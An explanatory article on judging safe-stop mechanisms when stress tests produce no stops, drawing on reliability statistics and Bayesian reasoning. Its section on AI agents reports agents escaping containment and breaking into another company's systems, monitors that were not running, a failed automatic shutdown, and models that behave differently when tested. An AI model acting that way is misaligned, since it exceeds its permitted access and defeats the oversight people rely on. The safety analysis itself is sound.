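# Can a system that never triggers its safe-stop under stress testing be judged unsafe?

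## What is a safe-stop, and what can it mean that one never triggered?

A safe-stop is a state, such as standstill or suspended action, that an automated system should enter when continuing would be dangerous. Factory machines and self-driving cars have safe-stops, and developers are building them for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Before such a system goes into use, engineers usually stress test it by running it under conditions harder than normal operation. Sometimes the system never enters its safe-stop during these tests.

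If a system never triggers its safe-stop under stress testing, the manufacturer will tend to take that as good news, since the system coped with bad conditions. An assessor may reply that a broken safe-stop wouldn't trigger either. Zero stops is consistent with both explanations, so the count can't settle which is right. Whether the assessor can call the system unsafe depends on what happened in those runs and on what would have happened if a stop had been necessary.

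### The parts of a safe-stop

A safe-stop relies on a danger signal, a quantity that the system measures or computes and that rises as the situation gets worse. The threshold is the value of the signal at which the system should stop. The trigger measures the signal, compares it with the threshold and starts the stopping action, such as braking or suspending a program. That action leaves the system in a state where it should do no harm.

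A hypothetical warehouse robot carries shelving units through aisles where people also walk. Its controller is learned, meaning its makers trained it on data instead of writing its rules of motion by hand. A separate trigger computes a danger score between 0 and 1 from the robot's speed, braking distance and distance to the nearest person or obstacle. When the score reaches 0.8, the trigger orders a safe-stop. The brakes close, the motors lose power, and the robot stands still with its load secured until someone releases it. The robot also halts many times a day to let a pallet truck pass or to set down a shelf, but these are not safe-stops, because the controller makes them as part of the job. A threshold of 0.95 would be more permissive, because the robot could reach a higher danger score before stopping.

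Any of these parts can fail while the others work. A dirty sensor can keep the score low, the threshold can be set too high to reach, or the process that compares the two can crash. In all three cases, the log shows no stop. Worn brakes are a little easier to detect, at least if the log records the trigger's commands as well as the robot's movements.

### Stops in machinery, on the road and in law

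In industrial machinery, the clearest example is safe torque off, a function of the electronic drive that feeds a motor. On command, the drive cuts off the energy the motor needs to produce torque. Nothing brakes the motor, so it coasts. A conveyor belt then coasts to a stop harmlessly, but a hoist without a mechanical brake drops its load.

In automated driving, the minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that a person or the driving system brings the car to when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car can stop on the hard shoulder or, if there is nowhere better, it may stop in its current lane. The danger signal is often something other than an obstacle, such as a failed sensor or weather the system wasn't designed for.

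*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, notes that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical interaction, and that the right response may be a "minimum-risk transition" that depends on the task. A robot that lowers its load and backs out of the aisle may therefore have made the right safe-stop, but a log that records only standstills won't include it.

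Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must supply it in a way that enables the people whom the deployer assigns to oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". This requirement is in paragraph 4(e) of Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in the version of 27 July 2026. The paragraph does not require an automatic trigger, so a person decides when to stop the system. What the overseer sees on the screen is the danger signal, and the point at which the overseer reaches for the button is the threshold. That threshold can drift through automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, which paragraph 4(b) names as something overseers need to stay aware of. An overseer who has come to trust the machine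 will press late or never, so a year without a press could be due to the overseer's trust as easily as to the machine's safe operation.

### The equivalent for AI agents in 2026

For AI agents, the safe-stop is at present a mixture of monitoring software and people on call. The best-documented example is OpenAI's, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post of 26 August, describes the changes the company made. Software monitors the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works, and automated alerts page researchers and security engineers when a model does something misaligned or dangerous. For the most severe alerts, the responders should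 pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the rule favours stopping when in doubt.

OpenAI told members of Congress, at least by reference, that its "end goal" is fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues. Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, two Democrats in the House of Representatives, had asked the company for information in August. The reply said that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to the Reuters account in The Indian Express, *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. The phrase "end goal" comes from the August post, and Constantin (2026) also places it there in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*. Casar (2026), writing back to the company on 2 September, dates the reply to 31 August and mentions that it referred him to the post.

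The safe-stop was an aim, and an aim can be far from a working mechanism. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown failed on 20 September after the monitoring system had raised an alert, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes monitoring across most of the company's internal and external deployments as one of several layers of protection. If one layer fails, others should prevent or limit the harm, or alert staff so that they can intervene.

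AI agents can also have a second safe-stop, in which the agent itself decides to stop. OpenAI wants agents that meet a broken or impossible task to ask for clarification or stop safely, and it is expanding its use of automatic graders that reward this in training. A tester has to count the two kinds of stop separately, because an agent that avoids setting off the monitor by giving up twenty impossible tasks on its own has a very different record from one that never gave up and never set off the monitor.

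### One hundred runs without a stop

Suppose the testers put the warehouse robot through 100 stress runs. They overload it, wet the floor, dim the lights, block aisles and pull dummies across its path. The robot finishes every run without a collision or a safe-stop.

To interpret that record, the testers need to know something about each run besides whether the robot stopped, namely whether it ought to have. A situation in which the system ought to stop, whether or not it does, is a demand. Engineers who work on safety functions use the word in much the same way. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives the example of a household smoke alarm, which senses the air all the time and may never in its life face a demand. Combining the two questions gives four cells:

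| | Stop needed | No stop needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop made** | Correct stop | False stop |
| **No stop made** | Missed demand | Quiet run |

A stop that comes too late to prevent harm also counts as a missed demand. If there are no stops of any kind, the upper row is empty and all 100 runs are either missed demands or quiet runs. The count of stops is zero whether all 100 runs were quiet or only 60 were and the robot drove on in the other 40 when it should have stopped.

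The natural measure of a trigger is the number of correct stops divided by the number of demands. The robot with 40 missed demands scores 0/40, a complete failure. The robot with 100 quiet runs scores 0/0, which is undefined, so those runs provide no evidence that its trigger works. They do provide some evidence about false stops, since none occurred, and this matters because a robot that constantly stops without cause is no use in a warehouse. But the absence of false stops doesn't show whether the robot would stop when it should.

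A robot can meet a safe-stop requirement without its safe-stop ever being tested. The requirement "Whenever a person is within braking distance, the robot stops" is met in every run where nobody comes that close. Such a run is a vacuous pass, meaning that the requirement counts as met only because the situation it governs never arose. If nobody comes within braking distance in 100 runs, all 100 are vacuous passes.

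To sort test runs into the two columns, we need a test oracle, which is whatever we use to judge after a run whether the system behaved correctly. It could be a person watching the video or a rule applied to distances measured with a ceiling camera. It should not be the robot's own danger score, because if the robot's sensor misses a worker, the score will also leave that worker out.

Even with good records, people can disagree about the sorting. Casar writes that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and that the company let evaluations continue each time. If those flags marked demands, that looks like two missed demands in a row. OpenAI's account of the July episode is somewhat different. It says its security team opened an incident and made repairs, and that evaluations then "resumed" before the people in charge understood what the activity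 meant. If so, there may have been a stop of sorts, which someone lifted too early. Whether the flags marked demands is easier to judge now than it was on 5 July. Testers can avoid this kind of argument with a seeded demand, which they create on purpose so that they know the right response beforehand. For example, they might push a dummy into the robot's path at a distance where only the safe-stop is an adequate response.

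### Four explanations

Let *d* be the probability that a test run contains a demand, and *p* the probability that the system misses a demand when there is one. Leaving false stops aside, the expected number of stops in 100 runs is

100 × *d* × (1 − *p*).

The expected number of stops is near zero if *d* is near zero, because there was hardly anything to stop for, or if *p* is near one, because the stop does not work. The expected number of missed demands, 100 × *d* × *p*, is zero when *d* is zero but 40 when *d* is 0.4 and *p* is one. Four explanations fit a record of zero stops, and they differ in their values of *d* and *p*.

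One possible explanation is luck. The tests could have produced a demand, and the stop would have worked, but no demand happened to occur. If one run in a hundred contains a demand, and the runs are independent, then 100 runs will contain none about 37% of the time. That chance falls with more runs, and we can use ordinary statistics to calculate how strongly 100 runs count against luck.

If the tests are too mild, repeating them doesn't help, because *d* stays near zero when the testers leave out whatever makes a stop necessary. A stress test can be severe in one respect and mild in another. It might overload a robot and put it on a wet floor, for example, but never include a worker crouching behind a shelf. The robot must ultimately be judged against its operational profile, the relative frequency of situations in real use, which may include many such workers. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied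 Intelligence* lists scenario coverage, exposure and duration as the limits of physical testing, while simulation is only as good as its model of the world. The gap between tests and real use is at least as wide for AI agents. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can place a model in every possible environment, so evaluations are proxies. It adds that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, which can make the estimate of its misbehaviour too high or too low.

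If the trigger is defective, *p* is near one. The threshold may be too permissive, so that every component works as designed but the design is wrong, as when the danger score reaches the threshold only once the robot is already touching someone. Or the safeguard may have a dormant fault, which stays hidden until the safeguard is needed, such as a loose cable between the trigger and the brakes. Smoke alarms have a test button to reveal such faults, and Intertek says owners should press it every month. The fault was simpler in OpenAI's July evaluations, where the chain-of-thought monitors were not running and so would have raised no alert whatever the agents did. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

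The explanation the manufacturer hopes for is that the system is robust. In this case, the tests were hard, but *d* was still near zero because the controller slowed the robot before blind corners and gave people room, which kept the danger score low. This is possible because demands depend on the system's own behaviour as well as on its surroundings.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A broken trigger won't be noticed if the tests are too mild to require a safe-stop, and it could go unnoticed for years if the controller is robust enough to rarely need one. After tests with no safe-stops, the probability of each explanation depends partly on how probable it was before the tests began.

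### Zero stops and zero accidents

The robot's 100 runs also ended without a collision, but this does not show that it never needed to stop, because a missed demand does not always end in harm. The robot might come round a corner too fast to brake for a worker, who jumps back, and the log would show no stop and no accident. If one missed demand in 50 leads to harm, 40 missed demands will pass without an accident about 45% of the time. Task completion rates are no better as a guide. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that they combine safe successes with successes achieved through unsafe behaviour.

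A second robot might also hit nothing in 100 runs but make 30 safe-stops. Its controller may well be worse than the first robot's, but if the stops were correct, its safe-stop has worked 30 times, while the first robot's record has no example of a working safe-stop. A record with zero stops and an accident is easier to interpret than either. If a timely stop would have prevented the harm, there was a missed demand. That condition needs checking, because a shelf may fall on a robot that is already standing still, and a stop can itself cause harm, as with the hoist.

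### Three verdicts

"Unsafe" is ambiguous, because people use it both for a machine they know to be dangerous and for one they have no good reason to trust. Three verdicts separate these uses. A system is *shown safe* if the evidence supports the claim that its risk of harm, in a stated use, is below a limit set in advance. It is *shown unsafe* if the evidence supports the claim that the risk is above that limit, and *not shown safe* if the evidence supports neither claim. This last verdict describes the evidence, so a system that receives it may still be safe.

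All three apply to a particular configuration in a particular setting. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* ties every claim of trustworthiness to a given system, body, range of tasks and environment, and rules out presuming that the evidence still holds after a material change. A new version of the learned controller is presumably such a change, so a robot shown safe in March can return to "not shown safe" in April because its controller was updated, even if nothing has gone wrong.

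The difference between "not shown safe" and "shown unsafe" matters more to the manufacturer than to a buyer who puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. For that buyer, "not shown safe" is reason enough to decline the robot. The manufacturer can answer "not shown safe" with further tests, but has to answer "shown unsafe" with a different robot or a narrower use. A verdict on the safe-stop is also different from a verdict on the robot. If the testers open the casing after the hundredth run and find the loose cable, they have shown that the safe-stop is defective. Whether they have shown that the robot is unsafe depends on how often it would need the stop in a real warehouse, and the 100 runs may not have resembled one.

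## How much do zero events in a number of tests prove?

Luck is the easiest of the four explanations to deal with, because we can calculate how often a robot that sometimes stops would get through 100 runs without stopping. Let *s* be the probability that the robot makes a safe-stop in any one run, and assume for now that the runs are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the chances in another. The probability of no stop is then 1 − *s* in one run and (1 − *s*)^*n* across *n* runs.

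If *s* were large, a long series without a stop would be very unlikely. We can therefore rule out every value of *s* that gives such a series a probability below some small number α, chosen in advance. The largest value we can't rule out solves (1 − *s*)^*n* = α, so it is

*s* = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

The usual choice is α = 0.05, which gives the upper 95% confidence bound. For 100 runs, this bound is 2.95%. The 95% means that if many testers calculated such bounds for many robots, at least 95% of the time the bound would be at or above that robot's true rate. It is not the probability that this robot's rate is below 2.95%, which also depends on what we believed about the robot before testing.

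For large *n*, the formula is very close to ln(1/α)/*n*. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so zero events in *n* runs gives a bound of about 3/*n*. This is called the "rule of three". At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explains the rule to doctors, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. The rule is close even for 20 patients, giving a bound of 15% when the exact figure is 14%.

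Even when no events occur, the maximum risk can be high. In one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples, a new contrast agent for X-ray images caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule gives a maximum risk of 1.8%. The old agent's known risk was 0.15%, so the new one could still be twelve times as dangerous. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could have been as high as 0.4% in one series and 12% in another.

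The bound is a worst case, though, and the most likely value is much lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) considers a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors and sees no harm. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3%, but the paper proposes 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate, which gives 0.4%. Prior knowledge can matter even more. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) returns to the contrast agent with an assessor who expected its risk to be about the same as the old agent's and was 95% sure that it was less than five times as high. After the 167 patients, that assessor can be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. Whether the lower figure can be trusted depends on whether the assessor had good reasons for the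 initial belief.

People also misread the 3 in the rule as a forecast. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, object to treating it as a reasonable upper limit on the number of future events. If the robot's true stop rate were 2.95%, the next 100 runs would contain more than three stops about a third of the time.

### A bound on stops is not a bound on risk

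Suppose that 5% of the stress runs contained a demand and that the safe-stop always worked. The chance of seeing no stop in 100 runs would then be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the testers see no stop, they can safely reject that combination, but they can't tell which assumption is wrong. Far fewer than 5% of the runs may have contained a demand, or 5% may have contained one and the safe-stop never worked, which would guarantee no stops. Even if the safe-stop worked half the time, the stop rate would be only 2.5%, and 100 runs would pass without a stop about 8% of the time.

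In the previous section's notation, and again ignoring false stops, *s* = *d* × (1 − *p*). The 2.95% bound applies to this product, so it does not limit *d* or *p* individually.

An upper bound is cautious only when higher values are worse, and Winkler and colleagues describe a case in which they weren't. The newborn daughter of one of the three was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false-positive rate, and the test had not yet given a false positive. The rule of three puts that rate at 0.023% at most, which gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. A best estimate of the rate, which drew on what medical experts knew about the test, gives a 5.3% chance. The upper bound therefore made the danger to the child look about a third as large as the best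 estimate did.

With the robot, too, a warehouse manager who worries about interruptions can treat 2.95% as a cautious figure, since at worst about one run in 34 will end in a stop. But it isn't cautious for an assessor who worries about people in the aisles, because a high stop rate might be good news.

### Counting demands instead of runs

The assessor wants a bound on *p*, the probability that the robot misses a demand. The same formula gives one if *n* is the number of demands and the event that didn't happen is a missed demand. If the robot faces *m* demands and stops correctly at every one, the upper bound on *p* is 1 − α^(1/*m*).

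| Demands, all met with a correct stop | Upper bound on *p*, 95% confidence | Upper bound on *p*, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 36.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| 4,603 | 0.065% | 0.10% |

The top row applies to 100 quiet runs. With no demands, the probability of seeing no missed demand is 1 whatever *p* is. We therefore can't rule out any value of *p*, including 100%, and another 10,000 quiet runs wouldn't change that.

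If the testers know that 40 of the 100 runs contained a demand, the absence of stops is evidence that the robot is unsafe. It missed all 40, so with 95% confidence it misses at least 92.8% of demands.

The manufacturer can learn something from runs without a stop, but the log alone is not enough. Suppose someone checks the video of all 100 runs and confirms that none contained a missed demand. The probability that a run contains one, *d* × *p*, is then at most 2.95%. This bound on risk holds even if the trigger is broken, because a controller that avoids dangerous situations keeps *d* low. But the bound is weak. At 50 runs a day, it allows about one and a half missed demands daily, and it applies to the warehouse only if demands are no more frequent there than in the tests.

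### How many demands a regulator might want

Nuclear engineers have had to do this arithmetic for their own safe-stop. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a computer system that has to shut down a reactor when sensor readings call for it. The required probability of failure on demand, *p*, was one in a thousand. That is modest for a reactor, but the plant had other defences, notably a simple backup system without software. The operating company had a simulator that could produce demands in realistic proportions, and the parties accepted that they could tell whether the system had responded correctly to each one.

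Showing that the requirement is met at 99% confidence takes 4,603 demands without a failure, because 0.999^4,603 is just under 0.01. The parties settled on 5,000. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) gives the same figures for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station: 5,000 simulated demands for a claimed failure probability of one in a thousand at 99% confidence.

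A system that passes such a test has shut the reactor down 4,603 times without a failure, whereas the robot's record contains no stops.

If the reactor system fails once in 6,636 demands, the 99% bound is again one in a thousand. A regulator would still reject the system because the failure has revealed a fault, and Littlewood and Wright think it reasonable not to license a safety-critical system with a known fault, however good its test results are. The manufacturer has to repair the fault, and the regulator then counts only failure-free operation since the last repair.

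Littlewood and Wright show that it can be too lenient to make the repaired system start again and pass the same test of 4,603 demands. Starting again ignores the early failure, which was also evidence, perhaps of a careless development team or an overly complicated design. A manufacturer could also keep trying until it gets lucky, since a system that fails on average one demand in a thousand passes this test about once in a hundred attempts.

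They propose a test whose length depends on the failures so far. They start with no information about *p*, treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so the system must first handle 4,602 demands without failing. If it fails on the 1,000th demand, it must handle a further 5,635 without failing after the repair. If it fails on the last one, it needs only 2,033 more, because the long run of successes before the failure still counts as evidence. The calculation doesn't allow for a repair that introduces a new fault.

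Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating 99% confidence as near certainty that *p* is at most one in a thousand. In the remaining 1% of cases, *p* could be anything up to 1, and the test does not show how high it is.

### Assumptions that stress tests break

These calculations are only as good as the conditions under which the tests took place. IEC 61508, an international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, recommends statistical testing and states what it assumes. For a safeguard that rarely faces a demand, Bishop and Povyakalo list five assumptions:

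- The test cases have the same distribution as the demands in real operation.
- The runs are independent of one another with respect to the cause of a failure.
- There is an adequate way to detect any failure that occurs.
- There are more than 100 test cases.
- None of them ends in a failure.

The reactor system comes close to meeting all of these. Operators normally reset it after each shutdown, so the software always starts from the same state. Every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown, so a failure is easy to spot. The robot's 100 runs are one short of the required number, even if we count each run as a demand.

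A stress test deliberately breaks the assumption about distribution. Testers choose wet floors and blocked aisles because they are harder than ordinary conditions, so the tests contain more hard cases than normal use does. A manufacturer may reply that this errs on the safe side, since a robot that copes with the worst conditions will surely cope with normal ones. That argument is a good one for a steel frame or a brake disc, because more load means more strain, so a part that holds two tonnes will also hold one.

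The argument mostly fails for software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say that software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than when some stress factor gets too high. They consider software stress testing much more useful for debugging than for measuring dependability. The robot's learned controller could get through every overloaded run and then fail with half a load, in good light, next to a worker in a reflective vest. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on assessing critical systems, argues just as firmly that even small differences between test conditions and real use matter. Software contains a great many sharp choice points, so a slightly different mix of inputs can produce very different behaviour, and an assessor can't make up for the mismatch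 by claiming slightly less confidence.

The runs usually aren't independent either, though this is less deliberate. Testers tend to set up a scene and run it several times. If the 100 runs are ten scenes repeated ten times each, and the robot does much the same thing in every repetition of a scene, the testers have something closer to ten independent results than 100. The 95% upper bound on the stop rate then rises from 2.95% to about 26%.

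Detecting failures depends on the test oracle. If the person watching the video notices only half of the missed demands, observing none in 100 runs bounds half the true rate at 2.95%, so the true rate could be as high as 5.9%. Stress tests probably make missed demands harder to notice, since dim light and clutter affect the video camera as well as the robot. If the oracle relies on the robot's own danger score, it may detect no missed demands at all, and then the runs set no bound on the rate.

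### Why tests can't demonstrate very low failure rates

Testing can support a claim of one failure in a thousand, but some systems must be far more reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. This is reasonable for a fleet, because even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft would have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each plane has many critical systems.

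Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to test a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce the wait to 114 years, but fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Even if no failures occur, the rule of three implies that demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about three times the average wait for a failure.

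Butler and Finelli considered whether developers could find faults, fix them and extrapolate the improvement. They used data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as its developers removed six bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures are found early, and those that remain rarely show up. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

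Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit with Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates a prior belief. An assessor who starts with no idea of the failure rate, and then sees a system run for some period without failing, should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, the assessor would need to have already seen it do so for a billion hours. An assessor with less evidence could reach that conclusion only by being nearly convinced of it beforehand, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a good development process or a record of similar products can justify so strong a belief.

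A safe-stop's reliability is easier to demonstrate by testing than that of flight controls, because demands on a safe-stop are rare and testers can create them instead of waiting for them. Suppose each robot will face one demand a month. Testers can create 4,603 realistic demands, at six minutes each, in 19 days of continuous testing. If the robot stops correctly every time, they can claim with 99% confidence that it misses no more than one demand in a thousand. At that limit, a single robot would miss about one demand every 83 years, but a fleet of 1,000 robots could still miss 12 a year.

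A simple safeguard alongside a complicated controller also helps. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system with two channels. One does the normal work and is too complex to be free of faults. The other only brings the system to a safe state when the first fails, and is so simple that it might have no faults. If tests put the complex channel's failure probability at one in a thousand, and inspection and proof put the chance of any flaw in the simple one at one in a thousand, multiplying the two gives one in a million. The assessor must then add the chance that a single cause, such as a misunderstood requirement, makes both fail. If that chance is one in 100,000, the total is about 1.1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the common cause. A separate trigger like the warehouse robot's could serve as the simple channel, but the case for it would have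 to come from examining its design, since runs in which it never triggers don't test it.

### What a record without failures can leave out

Most assessors work from logs, often with details missing, rather than from a purpose-built test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how much harm these gaps do. The system it studies is a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which repeatedly decides whether to allow the planned manoeuvre or intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening without need (a false stop) or by allowing something dangerous (a missed demand). A coarse log might record the number of failures but not which kind each one was.

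The study is mathematical, and its scenarios are hypothetical. Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, such as being 90% sure that the monitor meets its design target. Of all the prior beliefs consistent with that statement, the method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the monitor after the data. They prove four theorems that give this worst case, two for logs that record the kind of failure and two for logs that don't.

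The detail missing from the coarse log makes no difference as long as there are no failures. All four theorems require the same number of failure-free decisions for 95% confidence, since zero failures means zero of each kind. After a single failure, the required numbers differ. In one scenario, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. With a log that identifies the mistake, the assessor needs roughly another ten trillion correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as with the coarse log. Under weaker prior assumptions, the assessor cannot regain that confidence however many correct decisions follow.

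The less informative log thus leads to the more optimistic conclusion, even though the method is meant to be conservative. A very sceptical assessor can suppose that a good monitor virtually never makes one of the two kinds of mistake. If the log records a mistake of that kind, the monitor almost certainly isn't a good one. A log that records only "one failure", without its kind, doesn't allow this inference. To correct for this, Salako and Muhammad work out the result for every possible division of the failures into the two kinds and accept the worst.

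They also examine doubt about whether the tests are independent, in which case confidence from a failure-free record can rise at first and then fall as the record grows. Their data rest on another assumption that matters for the robot, which is that someone has credibly determined the right answer for every decision. Judging a monitor's intervention may require simulating what would have happened without it. The 100 runs without a stop should be fairly easy to check for missed demands, because the testers can look at what happened next.

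## Can a perfect record make a system look less safe?

A perfect record can count against a system if a fault in the tests explains it better than a good system does. The confidence bounds in the previous section leave this out, because they start from the assumption that the tests worked. To allow for the possibility that they didn't, we need Bayes' rule, which compares two explanations, A and B, of the same results:

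odds of A against B after the tests = odds before the tests × P(results | A) / P(results | B).

Here P(results | A) is the probability of getting these results if A is true. If A makes the results more probable than B does, the odds shift towards A. If both make them equally probable, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. So good results can lower our confidence in a system if a good system was less likely to produce them than a bad system with a faulty test.

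### Pots, witnesses and prime numbers

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) begins with a Roman pot dug up in Britain that is equally likely to be British or Italian. A laboratory can test it for a trace element found in British clay. The test comes out positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. Some potters added the element during manufacture, and their pots make up 1% of all finds. Half of these pots are British, and they test positive 90% of the time wherever they come from.

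The first few positive results make a British origin more likely, and its probability peaks at about 95% after five in a row. It then falls to 90% after ten positives and 62% after 20, and approaches 50% as the positives continue. An uncontaminated British pot would test positive 20 times in a row only 0.08% of the time, compared with 12% for a contaminated pot. After 20 positives, the pot is therefore probably contaminated, and the test can't show where a contaminated pot was made. In the same model, 18 positives and two negatives would give a 91% chance of a British origin, so this mixed record is much stronger evidence of that origin than 20 straight positives.

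The same thing happens with witnesses at a police line-up. Using data from experiments with staged crimes, Gunn and colleagues estimate that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They then assume that 1% of line-ups are so biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect whether he is guilty or not. If the suspect was equally likely to be guilty or innocent beforehand, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. Further unanimous witnesses lower it, and with 13 it is down to 52%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

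The 1% and the 90% are assumptions, and Gunn and colleagues suspect that more than 1% of real line-ups are biased. They also cite the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges condemned him. Their model gives that rule a statistical basis, but the judges talked to one another, so the model's exact figures mean little for that court.

Gunn and colleagues' last example is closer to a safe-stop. Cryptographic software often needs to check that a large number is prime, and a common test wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. Repeating the test 64 times should reduce the chance of error to 1 in 2^128. But a memory error can change a single bit of the program so that it accepts every number. They estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion if the program stays in memory for a month. Repeating the test can't reduce the risk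 of error below that figure, so after about 21 repetitions, the other 43 add almost nothing. The remedy is memory that detects and corrects its own errors. A loose cable between the robot's trigger and its brakes is a similar fault, because runs in which the robot has no reason to stop don't make the fault less likely, however many there are.

### The robot's 100 runs

Suppose that before the tests, the assessor is 80% sure that the tests are hard and the trigger is sound, in which case each run has a 5% chance of a safe-stop. The assessor gives a 10% chance to mild tests, 5% to a defective trigger and 5% to a robust system, and expects no stops in any of these three cases. Only luck could explain 100 runs without a stop in the first case, so the four cases match the four explanations from the first section. For simplicity, we assume that exactly one case is true.

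| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of no stop in 100 runs | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tests, sound trigger (luck) | 80% | 0.59% | 0.0047 | 2.3% |
| Mild tests | 10% | 100% | 0.10 | 48.8% |
| Defective trigger | 5% | 100% | 0.05 | 24.4% |
| Robust system | 5% | 100% | 0.05 | 24.4% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of all four, which is 0.2047. The probability of a defective trigger has risen from 5% to 24% because the assessor expected some stops and there were none, even though nothing looks wrong in the log of any run. Whether 24% is enough to call the robot unsafe depends on how bad a wrong verdict would be in either direction.

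The probability of a robust system has gone up by the same factor, so the manufacturer can also claim that the record supports its case. Mild tests are still twice as likely as a defective trigger, as they were before the 100 runs. A log without stops is certain under all three explanations, so the fraction in Bayes' rule is 1 for any pair of them. Another 100 runs without a stop would reduce the probability of luck to about 0.01% and leave mild tests at 50% and the other two at 25% each, and ten million more would change almost nothing. To separate the three, testers need an observation that is more likely under one than under another, such as the robot's response to a seeded demand.

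The video can help too, but less than one might expect. If the tests were hard and the trigger defective, about five of the 100 runs should contain a missed demand. Suppose now that more than one explanation can be true. The trigger has a 5% chance of being defective whatever the tests are like, and there is an 85% chance that the tests produce demands in 5% of runs and a 15% chance that they produce none. From the log alone, the assessor should put the probability of a defective trigger at 25%, almost the same as before. If a reliable check of the video then finds no missed demands, that probability returns to exactly 5%. A run with neither a stop nor a missed demand is a run without a demand, and in this model the frequency of demands doesn't depend on whether the trigger works. Together, the log and video reduce the probability that the tests produced demands at the expected rate from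 85% to 3%, but they provide no evidence about whether the trigger is defective.

Very long records can separate explanations that differ only slightly. Suppose that mild tests, one of the four explanations, cause a stop only once in 1,000 runs on average. After 3,000 runs without a stop, the probability that the tests were mild falls to about 5%, while a defective trigger and a robust system are each at 48%. The extra runs have made both of these explanations more likely, although only one of them means the system is safe.

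### How much depends on the starting beliefs

The starting probabilities of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% are only an illustration, and other assessors could reasonably choose different ones. The next table shows four assessors' probabilities before and after the same 100 runs.

| Assessor | | Luck | Mild tests | Defective trigger | Robust system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original one | before | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
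| | after | 2.3% | 48.8% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Admires the controller | before | 80% | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| | after | 2.3% | 9.8% | 4.9% | 83.0% |
| Distrusts the trigger | before | 80% | 4% | 15% | 1% |
| | after | 2.3% | 19.5% | 73.3% | 4.9% |
| Almost sure that tests and trigger are sound | before | 99% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| | after | 37.0% | 31.5% | 15.8% | 15.8% |

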